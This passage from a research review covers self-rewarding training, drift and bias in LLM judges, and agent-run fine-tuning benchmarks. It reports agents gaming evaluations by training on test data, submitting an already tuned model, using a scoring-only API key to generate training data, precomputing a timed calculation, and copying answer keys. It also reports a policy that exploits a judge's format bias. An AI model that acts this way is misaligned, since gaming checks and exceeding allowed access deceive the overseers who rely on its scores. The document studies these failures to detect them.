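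| 3 | 34.9% / 34.6% | 1,967 | 35.5% / 37.2% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% / 35.4% | 2,005 | 39.4% / 39.5% | 2,003 |

Self-rewarding gained 10 points here with almost no change in answer length, so the method can do more than lengthen answers, at least according to a GPT-4 judge. Its gains had nearly stopped by round 4, while Meta-Rewarding still gained 4 points. But by then Meta-Rewarding needed much stronger length control, with ρ at 0.4 compared with 0.1 for self-rewarding. Without length control, Meta-Rewarding's answers would have averaged 2,212 characters.

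Whether the judging improved is less clear. On 170 pairs of answers by the original model, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% before any training to 57.4% after round 4, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 3.8 points. The grades also became more generous. When the model compared two judgments with different grades, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% in round 2. After two rounds of this training, its average grade for answers by the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

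### How a small preference grows

Suppose a judge slightly prefers the longer of two equally good answers. The chosen answers will be a little longer than the rejected ones on average, so DPO will make longer answers more probable. In the next round the candidates are longer, and the judge again prefers the longest. If the model is its own judge, training also changes the weights used for grading, which may strengthen the preference for length.

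Here is an example with invented numbers. The policy writes two equally good answers to each prompt, one 200 characters longer than the other. The average length starts at 1,000 characters. The judge gives a small bonus for length, so it chooses the longer answer 55% of the time. The chosen answers are therefore 200 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 20 characters longer on average than the rejected ones. Suppose each round of training raises the average length by five times this gap, and the judge's 5-point excess over 50% doubles every round.

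| Round (invented) | Judge picks the longer answer | Gap between chosen and rejected | Length after the round | Length with the judge frozen at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 20 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 60% | 40 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 70% | 80 | 1,700 | 1,300 |

No answer has become any better. Freezing the judge prevents the acceleration, but the answers still get longer every round.

Repeated tuning can also make answers shorter. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a project on making a model's answers sound more natural, the judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of pairs. By the second iteration, the policy's answers averaged only 75 characters, and the researchers rejected that model. Balancing lengths across the dataset didn't help, because DPO learns from each pair separately. Adding a small amount of ordinary supervised training brought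 the length back to 213 characters, within the intended range.

The judge may not be the only reason answers grow longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the preferences a policy learns through DPO can be only weakly related to length on the training pairs but strongly related on the policy's own new answers.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors get worse when the judge changes along with the model being trained. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety questions, with GPT-5 as the outside grader, and deliberately reversed 15% of the model's correct grades. After an identical first round, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points by round 3 if the model kept grading itself, but by only 0.1 points if the judge stayed frozen. This is good evidence that a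 changing judge makes errors worse, although the reversed grades were random and a consistent bias might behave differently.

The model each round starts from also matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them with DPO to prefer the latest model's answers to the original's. The trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model, but it mostly stayed the same or faded when each round restarted from the original model with new data. No judge chose the pairs, so the experiment only tested what happens when the preference is fixed in advance.

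### When the gains stop

Three self-rewarding runs by Zhu and colleagues without any deliberate errors ended very differently. These are the results over three rounds, again on safety questions with GPT-5 as the outside grader:

- Llama-3.1-8B improved from 89.9% to 92.2% in answer quality, and its grades agreed with GPT-5's more often, up from 84.8% to 91.1%.
- Qwen-2.5-7B went from 86.6% to 88.8%, 89.8% and 90.1%, with smaller gains each time.
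- Llama-3.2-3B collapsed from 88.6% to 45.4%, while agreement fell from 71.8% to 44.4%.

The model that collapsed wrote good answers at the start but was worse than Llama-3.1-8B at judging them. Checking only the answers would have given a developer little warning of the collapse.

Gains shrink partly because the best and worst answers become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers during self-rewarding and found that the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. DPO updates the policy in the direction that separates the two answers, so the update is small when they are nearly the same. If the judge's preference for length stayed constant, it would also decide more pairs as the difference in quality shrank.

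Wang and colleagues instead took some of the rejected answers from the original model and some of the chosen answers from a temporarily trained future version. With about the same amount of computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached a 29.44% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding.

Gains can continue beyond three or four rounds. In *ALMA* (2024), Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues trained a judge on 4,000 human scores plus 20,000 of its own, then used it for ten rounds. Scores from GPT-4o rose from 7.94 to 8.22 out of 10, and those from a separate reward model rose from 7.78 to 8.34. The researchers used new prompts every round, included answers from early checkpoints, and restarted training from the base model each time. The restarts are consistent with what Roe and colleagues found.

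### Judges going out of date

Freezing the judge stops its grades from changing its own weights, but the answers it has to grade keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They split nine open models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%. For each problem, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so every comparison had a known winner.

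They then trained nine judges on the weaker models' answers, using three base models and three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and both together. All nine were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the same test, so outdated training data caused at least part of the drop. Part of it could also be because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

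On old answers, the newer judges' accuracy ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those answers, so they lost little. Updating an old judge by training it further on newer answers also worked. With DPO, this recovered about 4 points for each of the three base models. For two of them, that was most or all of the benefit of training a new judge.

Judges often did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training than on familiar questions with new answers, by up to 10.2 points. This complicates repeated tuning, because new prompts help keep the policy from overfitting.

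If a developer keeps one fine-tuned judge across many rounds, each new policy is in effect a newer model, and the judge may become less accurate without any visible change in its scores. The problem could be worse than in the shelf-life experiments, where nobody had trained the answering models against the judges.

### Updating the judge between rounds

Freezing a judge still has good reasons behind it. A frozen judge's scores are comparable between rounds, and *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a changing reward can destabilise training. A reasonable compromise is to keep the judge fixed during a round and update it before the next. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which updating the reward model between rounds gave success rates 8 to 12 points higher than keeping it fixed. In another project the survey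 covers, human experts settled disagreements about a judge's rubric, and the judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. Each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers and trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation decreased, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, but some remained after round 4, and the gains shrank after round 3 with most methods. Restarting the policy from its original version was most robust, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

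New labels help only if they don't share the old judge's bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the preference data favoured a biased kind of answer, and retraining the reward model didn't slow the growth of the bias in rounds 2 and 3. The bias grew more slowly in rounds 4 and 5, largely because nearly all the policy's answers already had it, so the chosen and rejected answers no longer differed in bias.

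## AI agents that fine-tune models over repeated rounds

In the self-rewarding experiments, researchers designed the loop and the model only supplied answers and grades. During 2026, several teams tested AI agents that run the loop themselves. An agent here is a language model inside software, called a harness, that lets it run commands, search the web and read the results. The agent chooses the data for fine-tuning another model, reads the scores and decides what to change. The scores guide these decisions even when they aren't part of a loss function, so one misleading score can waste several rounds.

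### ParetoRSI-Gym: five rounds with answer keys

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five rounds to improve a small open model in maths, science, medicine, finance and code, all at once. The model was scored on accuracy, using answer keys or by running its code. No LLM judge was involved, so the experiment shows how the loop behaves without a judge's errors.

A round gives the agent about 30 minutes and goes like this:

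1. The agent reads its latest scores and the model's answers to the visible test questions, including which ones were wrong. It never sees the answer key.
2. It writes a plan based on its notes from earlier rounds.
3. It searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, and downloads data. The harness rejects any example that shares a run of 13 words with a test question.
4. It picks up to 40,000 examples, a learning rate and a checkpoint to start from, which can be the original model or the result of any earlier round.
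5. The harness fine-tunes that checkpoint for one epoch and scores it on the visible questions.
6. The agent revises its notes, and the next round begins.

After the last round, the researchers scored the checkpoints on hidden tests. The code test used questions from a different benchmark, and the tests for the other four subjects used unseen questions from the same benchmarks.

The proxy-best checkpoint is the one with the highest average score on the visible questions. Averaged over three base models and five subjects, it beat the starting model on the hidden tests by 2.3 points when the agent was Claude Code with Opus 5, and by 0.6 points with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. With CheetahClaw, an open-source harness running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 0.3 points worse than the starting model. CheetahClaw ran only once per base model, and repeated runs of the other agents usually varied by one to three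 points per subject, so its 0.3-point drop is indistinguishable from no change. Most of Claude Code's gain came from Ministral-3-3B, where it averaged 5.3 points, compared with 1.6 on Qwen3-4B and about zero on Olmo-3-7B.

In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the visible score peaked before the last round. If all five rounds were equally good, the last would score highest only one time in five, so about seven of nine runs would peak early by chance. The count shows that the agents did not improve steadily, but not that they made things worse.

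The hidden tests are better evidence of a decline. Claude Code's final checkpoints were only about 1.0 point better than the starting models, compared with 2.3 for its proxy-best checkpoints. Nobody used the hidden questions to choose a checkpoint, so lucky visible scores can't explain the difference. One of its runs on Ministral shows how a gain can slip away. These are changes on the hidden tests, in points:

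| Round | Trained from | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | +3.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +10.0 | +2.9 |
| 2 | Round 1 | +3.8 | +2.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 3 | Round 1 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.4 | +7.4 |
| 4 | Round 3 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +16.7 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +5.9 |
| 5 | Original | −1.8 | −0.5 | +11.3 | +3.0 | +11.3 | +4.7 |

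After performance in medicine dropped in round 2, the agent went back to the round 1 checkpoint and rebuilt its medical data. The model then improved in every subject in round 3. The round 3 checkpoint also had the highest visible score, so an agent that submitted its best-scoring checkpoint would have kept the gain.

Visible gains carried over best in medicine and code, where the nine proxy-best checkpoints gained an average of 4.3 and 3.2 points, respectively, on the hidden tests. In one run by Codex on Qwen3-4B, visible and hidden scores moved in the same direction, and on code the hidden gain reached 11 points while the visible gain never exceeded 3. The largest hidden gain, from 23.7% to 38.5% in medicine on Ministral, came partly from formatting rather than knowledge, because the original model often failed to end its answer with an option letter.

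The models usually got worse at maths. In one run on Olmo, Claude Code chose short worked solutions to fit more examples within the limit on training tokens. The model had been getting maths problems right by reasoning at length, and its score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, the agent fine-tuned the original model on long solutions and recovered the loss with a seventh as many examples. Reading the data might have prevented the mistake, but in 49 of 50 logged rounds the agent did not open a single example in full.

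Wang and colleagues also had people choose training examples from those the agent had downloaded. Averaged over the five subjects, the resulting models scored about the same as the best agent's models on Qwen3-4B, 1 point higher on Olmo and 7 points higher on Ministral. Accurate scores and a hidden test were evidently not enough for the agents to select data as well as people did.

### PostTrainBench: two targets with a judge

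*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. An agent gets a base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. It may use any training method and run the benchmark's scoring script any number of times. With four base models and seven target benchmarks, a full evaluation takes 28 runs.

Five of the targets have checkable answers. GPT-5-mini judges the other two:

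- ArenaHard-Writing is a creative-writing test. The judge compares the model's answers with those of Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model.
- HealthBench-Easy consists of 245 medical conversations, each with a rubric for the judge to apply.

These are the average scores on the judged targets over the four base models:

| Model | ArenaHard-Writing | HealthBench-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 1.3% | 9.5% |
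| Base models with examples in the prompt | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Tuned by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Tuned by GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| Tuned by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Official tuned versions | 70.2% | 43.3% |

The models the agents fine-tuned beat the base models, but did little better than the base models did with a few examples in the prompt. On HealthBench-Easy, none of the agents matched the result from adding examples to the prompt. Base models often fail these tests because they don't follow the expected format, which a few examples or a little fine-tuning can fix. On function calling, where a model must write exact commands for other software, Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9%.

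The agents also optimized for the judge's scores less directly than they could have. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning. The only reinforcement learning was GRPO, which Claude agents used on some targets with checkable answers, with correctness as the reward. No agent used scores from the judge, GPT-5-mini, as a reward, so the judge affected training only through the agents' decisions.

The best agent scored 23.2% overall, compared with 51.1% for the official tuned versions of the same models. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, the best agent scored 27.9%.

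### Four ways a score-guided loop can fail

An agent can get a better score without a better model in four main ways, and each needs a different check:

| Failure | Score on new items with the same grader | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting the visible items | Falls | Items that the loop has never used |
| Chasing noise | Falls | A larger sample, or a standard error |
| Exploiting the judge | Stays high | Known answers, human ratings or a different judge |
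| Breaking the rules | Can stay high | An audit of the code, data and logs |

Overfitting and noise both produce scores that fall on new items, but only overfitting involves adapting the model or prompt to the visible items. The failures can occur together. For example, an agent that copies test questions into its training data breaks the rules and causes overfitting.

### Six rounds spent on a lucky score

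Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven frontier models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. In one task, an agent had to choose up to 5,000 of 50,000 examples for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with all the training settings fixed. The fine-tuned model was scored on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions such as a required format. IFEval uses a program to check the answers, so the task had no LLM judge to fool.

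The agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got a score of 0.52 in its second round. It had measured this on 50 prompts, so the model had passed 26 of them, where the original model would be expected to pass about 24. The agent then spent six rounds trying to reproduce or beat 0.52, with at least 20 minutes of training in each. (This account comes from the agent's own notes, which elsewhere put it at about eight rounds.)

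A score on 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.07. A model as good as the original would pass 26 or more of them about 30% of the time, and if an agent tested five such models, the chance of at least one doing so would be 83%. When the agent switched to all 541 prompts, the standard error fell to 0.021. The original model scored 0.473, and fine-tuning had generally made it worse. The agent's best result only matched the original, and it came from training on just eight examples in a single small update.

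The agent concluded that the fixed settings were too aggressive for a model that was already good at following instructions. It could have found this out much earlier by using the full test to compare the original model with models trained on a random selection of examples and on its own selection. Instead, it kept refining its selection, which couldn't fix the problem. For a while, it also relied on misleading scores from a script that reused old results.

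The model's notes were still useful. In them, it recommended running a full evaluation at the start and checking the standard error before acting on a result. When Li and colleagues gave the notes to the same model for a different task, its average score over three runs rose by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers chose this one pair of tasks as an example, and notes from earlier tasks lowered the average scores of two of the seven models.

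### A judge tuned on 15 cases

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automated loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In these loops, one language model rewrites the instructions in a prompt, another model carries them out, and the loop keeps the version with the best score. The models' weights don't change. This is a weaker form of optimisation than fine-tuning, which can change a model in ways that no prompt can, but both can favour changes that score well because of mistakes in the scoring.

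One loop tuned the judge itself, which rated the quality of software directories from 1 to 5. The loop rewrote the judge's instructions until its ratings exactly matched the human ratings on 80% of 15 directories. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% of the reference ratings on the full set of 54. The 15 were part of the 54, so the judge matched 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning and 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

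Part of that gap may have causes other than overfitting. Senior engineers had rated the 15 directories, but a language model calibrated to their ratings had labelled the other 39, so the labeller changed along with the cases. The 80% is also uncertain by about 10 points either way because it comes from only 15 cases. Still, a developer who trusted that figure would have greatly overestimated the judge, and any model trained on the judge's scores would have been exposed to far more errors than expected.

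A loop's gains can also appear to generalize when there is very little evidence that they do. On a set of 100 contracts, Wahi's loop raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 it could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 it could not. The 10.5-point gain is two contracts, and repeating a test with nothing changed often moved the result by one contract. Wahi nevertheless considers the results good evidence of a real improvement.

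### Writing for the judge

In another of Wahi's loops, the optimiser exploited the judge. An agent had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them, and the judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed introduction full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faults did not change.

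The separate precision figure exposed this because it didn't depend on how the explanations were worded. Grading new contracts with the same judge would not have exposed it. These are single runs with models from one family, so little can be inferred from them about how often this happens, but they show that a loop can find a judge's weakness without access to the judge's weights.

The software around a judge can be as exploitable as the judge itself. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. Human ratings were often close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder as its best rubric. A person caught the mistake, but a simple check that the replies contained ratings would also have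 caught it.

In *PostTrainBench*, the agent Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench evaluation files, extracted the common themes and rubric criteria, and wrote training examples to match. Whether this counts as exploiting the judge depends on what the examples taught. A model that learns to give the drug interaction warnings a rubric asks for has really improved, unlike one that learns to mention whatever these rubrics reward, whether or not a patient needs it. Rank and colleagues treated Kimi's approach as contamination of the training data. They give flagged runs the base model's score, so Kimi's average of 7.5% on HealthBench doesn't show whether the approach worked.

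### Breaking the rules

The rules of *PostTrainBench* forbid training on test data and submitting any model other than a fine-tuned version of the one provided. To enforce them, another agent reads the code from each run. An audit of the more recently added agents produced 23 flags for contaminated training data, spread over five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of them in 84 runs, eight on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The methods varied:

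- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code gave the purpose as "to overfit to GPQA", the name of the test.
- Opus 4.6 copied test problems into scripts that were supposed to create new examples. In one case it added "_custom" to the function names and left the problems otherwise unchanged.
- Opus 4.6 also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training data for those failures.

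Some cases may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, whose public dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions. But Kimi K2.5 clearly submitted an already tuned model on purpose. After several failed attempts to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, it submitted the official chat version and wrote in its script that it was doing so. Only an audit could show that the agent hadn't trained this model, because the chat version is better than the base model, and human ratings and new test questions would have confirmed that.

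Agents working on judged targets also had an access key to OpenAI's paid interface, because the judge ran through it. They were allowed to use the key only for scoring. While working on ArenaHard-Writing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction about two and a half hours into a run. More than four hours later, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

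They also suggest, on weak evidence, that more capable agents break rules more often. They base this on Opus 4.6, which had both the best score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags. The auditing agent can also miss violations or flag behavior that was allowed.

Other tests have found the same behaviour, at very different rates. Li and colleagues classified the best of three solutions for each combination of model and task. Of these 252 solutions, 16 exploited a quirk of the evaluation, including eight by GPT-5.5. *BaitBench* (2026) planted shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and its seven agents took them in 57.1% of runs on average, with rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. The two results aren't comparable, because Li and colleagues used ordinary tasks.

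An agent can carry a trick from one task to later ones through its notes. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded "semantic mocking" as a useful lesson from one task. When a later task asked it to speed up a standard calculation called SHA-256, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster.

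Wahi accidentally found an easy way to detect leaked answers. Agents with access to files had discovered stored results from earlier tests, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. With the files removed, the same agent passed 68.1%. The official answer to one of the 47 cases wrongly listed an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so a perfect score had to mean that the agent had seen the answer key. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases. An agent that recognised one could fail it on purpose, but Wahi has not yet seen this happen.

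## A run whose held-out score rose from 5% to 95% without better answers

A policy in reinforcement learning can end up exploiting a judge even without files to search or notes to keep, because training makes any rewarded kind of answer more probable. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case that turned up by accident.

Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at maths or ordinary questions. The project used GRPO to train each of four base models on each of four mixes of rewards, for 16 runs in total. One mix used only HotpotQA, a dataset of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, using the grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, and the policy received 1 for "correct" and 0 for anything else.

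To track progress, Su also had the policies answer 150 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Both versions ask for obscure facts, such as the birth date of a little-known artist. No policy trained on these questions, and GPT-4o graded these answers too.

In the run that trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, the SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. The HotpotQA score went from about 30% to about 95% at the same time. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

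A score of 95% was hardly believable. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on the full benchmark without search tools, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3% right. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on unrelated questions was very unlikely to have taught it obscure facts that the leading models of 2025 didn't know.

### Looking for the right answer

Su took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training and searched each one for the reference answer or its significant words. These are the results, converted from percentages to counts:

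| Model | Judge accepted | Contained the reference | Accepted without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 47 | 10 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, 45% HotpotQA | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The judge accepted 31.3% of the suspect policy's answers, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference. (The post's summary wrongly gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, which is actually 15%.) The number of accepted answers rose by 39 during training, and so did the number of accepted answers without the reference. The judge accepted 1 of the 138 answers that lacked the reference before training (0.7%) and 40 of 140 afterwards (29%).

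The 95% is the peak of a curve recorded during training, and Su doesn't explain why the final figure, 31.3%, is so much lower. The score may have fallen before the run ended, or the two measurements may have used different questions. All the checks concern the 31.3% figure.

On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the policy's answers, but only 16.0% contained the reference answer. The judge had accepted 24.0% of the original model's answers, so the policy may have become less accurate on the kind of question it was trained on.

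Searching for a string also misses correct answers that are worded differently, such as a date in another format. *CLEV* (2025), a study of automatic grading, found that exact matching, a stricter test than Su's, was too harsh overall, but that the matches it found agreed strongly with human judgment. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), yes-or-no grading against reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A grader that requires a strict format can also miss correct answers. *RLAR* (2026) reports policies that scored zero on a maths test after they started marking their final answers in the format a different test required.

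Some of the 40 answers could therefore be right. But the same search found only one or two such answers for each of the other three models, so correct paraphrases would have to be far more common in this run. Long answers are also more likely to include the right words by accident, which would make 6.7% too high.

### Grading the same answers again

Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. It accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of the SimpleQA answers, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and at least 95% of answers got the same grade every time. This rules out a lucky grading run, but a judge with a consistent bias would also pass this test. The standard deviation also doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 150 questions, which is about 3.8 points.

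Checking the judge on ordinary answers would have been falsely reassuring too. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA and its grading prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. Under their prompt, an answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, so the grader should have rejected nearly all of the 40. But those 300 answers didn't come from a policy that had trained against the grader for hundreds of steps.

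Haas and colleagues had already found weak points in this prompt. They graded each answer ten times with a lot of randomness and read the answers whose grades varied most. Extra information around a correct answer was a common cause of disagreement, so they rewrote the prompt to make the grader consider only the direct answer. Su's training judge used the original wording.

### Headers, bullets and invented context

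On HotpotQA, the suspect policy's answers were much longer than those from the other runs and had more bullet points and bold text. Markdown headers appeared in 59% of them, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and an invented "Key context" section appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13%.

The change may have been so sudden because GRPO gives large weight to rare successes. Once the judge accepts one wrong answer because of how it looks, training makes that style more likely on other questions too, so the judge accepts more answers like it.

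Su concludes that the formatting raised the judge's scores without better answers. To test this, Su had GPT-4o add headers, bullets and other structure to each model's answers, with instructions to leave the content unchanged, and then had the judge grade them again. Su repeated the test with a reformatter listed in the post as "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are different OpenAI models.

| Policy (Qwen3-4B) and benchmark | Before | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by "GPT-5 (o3)" |
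|---|---|---|---|
| Original, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| 45% HotpotQA, SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Original, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| 45% HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the scores of the normal policies by 7 to 17 points. Su argues that the suspect policy was already using the format the judge scored highest, so any change could only lower its score. Three of the suspect policy's four results fit this explanation, but reformatting by GPT-4o raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points, nearly as much as for the normal policies.

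The bigger problem is that the reformatter may have corrected some answers. In tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 34.4% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, GPT-5 50.9% and o3 51.6%. When GPT-4o reformatted the original Qwen3-4B's answers to 150 questions, 18 more were accepted. GPT-4o could probably have answered about 52 of those questions itself, so correcting Qwen3-4B's answers to about a third of those 52 would explain the whole gain. Corrections could also explain why the stronger reformatter produced larger gains, although a stronger model may also be better at formatting. Searching the reformatted answers for the reference answers would have largely shown whether this happened, but Su reports no such search.

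A second rewrite could help separate the effect of format from that of content. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that language models make changes they weren't asked to make, such as fixing typos when asked to alter the tone. The paper's solution is to rewrite the text to change the feature of interest, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Here, GPT-4o would add structure to an answer and then remove it. If it added a correct fact in the first rewrite, the fact would probably remain in the second, and any difference in the grades would come mainly from the format. This works only if the model's unwanted changes are about the same in both directions, and a model may well be more likely to add facts when it writes a new section than when it removes headers.

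Even a clear result on the effect of formatting wouldn't fully explain the original run. An invented "Key context" section adds false statements that may look like evidence for a wrong answer, so both its content and its format could have affected the judge's scores.

### Other evidence of format bias

Tests of OpenAI's judges outside training give different estimates of the bias towards formatting. Soumik found GPT-4o almost neutral. It favoured markdown by 10 percentage points overall, and on a sample of 30 pairs it chose markdown 53% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed one feature at a time from answers and found that the older GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with lists 75.75% of the time.

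Soumik's result is evidence against GPT-4o having a general bias toward markdown, but Soumik asked it to choose between two answers with the same content, while in Su's run it checked one answer at a time against a reference. A judge could show no bias toward markdown when comparing answers and still miss a wrong answer in a long, well-organised text.

Training can make a mild format bias much more visible. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data with every example containing bold text or lists removed, and it still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. Adding biased examples equal to 0.7% of the data raised this to 88%. They used four reward models, including the one trained on filtered data, to choose answers for DPO. The starting policy already used a lot of bold text and lists, and all four trained policies used more. Training can also make answers longer. In *RLAR*, policies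 trained against a GPT-5 judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies that got part of their reward from fixed rules.

### New questions and new graders

The SimpleQA questions would have exposed a policy that had only memorised answers to HotpotQA questions. To detect a policy that had learned to make GPT-4o accept wrong answers, evaluators need to check its answers against known correct ones or use a different grader.

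Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, built such a check into an experiment. A Qwen3-4B policy answered grade-school maths questions and judged its own answers without seeing any solutions. It then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept the known answers out of both training and judging, and used them only to measure accuracy. On 1,319 new questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. (Accuracy was this low because Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning.)

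Zhou also trained a policy with the same data and method but with the known answers as the reward. The judge's acceptance rate then rose no faster than accuracy. This is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the inflation. Su's case has no equally direct control. The wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted got shorter on average, so a developer who watched only for headers and growing length would have missed the problem.

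A different grader is a weaker check than known answers, because some exploits also raise other judges' scores, but it can be useful on tasks that have no answer key. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's prompt using one judge's scores, then had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, grade the results. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the original judge, so the improvement didn't depend on the first judge's preferences, although 12 tasks is very few.

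Reported gains on SimpleQA are worth checking this way whenever a similar judge supplied the rewards. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 factual questions, with a judge comparing its answers to the known ones. The model's SimpleQA accuracy rose from 18.9% to 28.3%. The gain may well be real, since the model's answers became shorter early in training and its score on another factual benchmark rose by 2.5 points. Counting the answers that contain the reference answer would be an easy way to check.

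### One bad run and a new judge

Su's evidence comes from a single run in a blog post. Of the 16 runs, 12 used GPT-4o's grades on HotpotQA and the other four rewarded only maths. One of the 12 went wrong. Chance probably plays a large part in whether a run goes wrong. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with a Gemma model and five random seeds, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and not at all in the other two. With another seed, Su's bad run might therefore turn out normal, and some of the normal runs might go wrong.

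Su later replaced the judge's long, example-filled prompt with a short one that asks whether the answer means the same as the reference. The new judge also runs at temperature 0 instead of 0.5, which makes its output less random, and can write at most 4 tokens instead of 10. Su has since trained many more models without seeing the problem again. But Su made all three changes at once, so there is no way to tell which helped, if any did.

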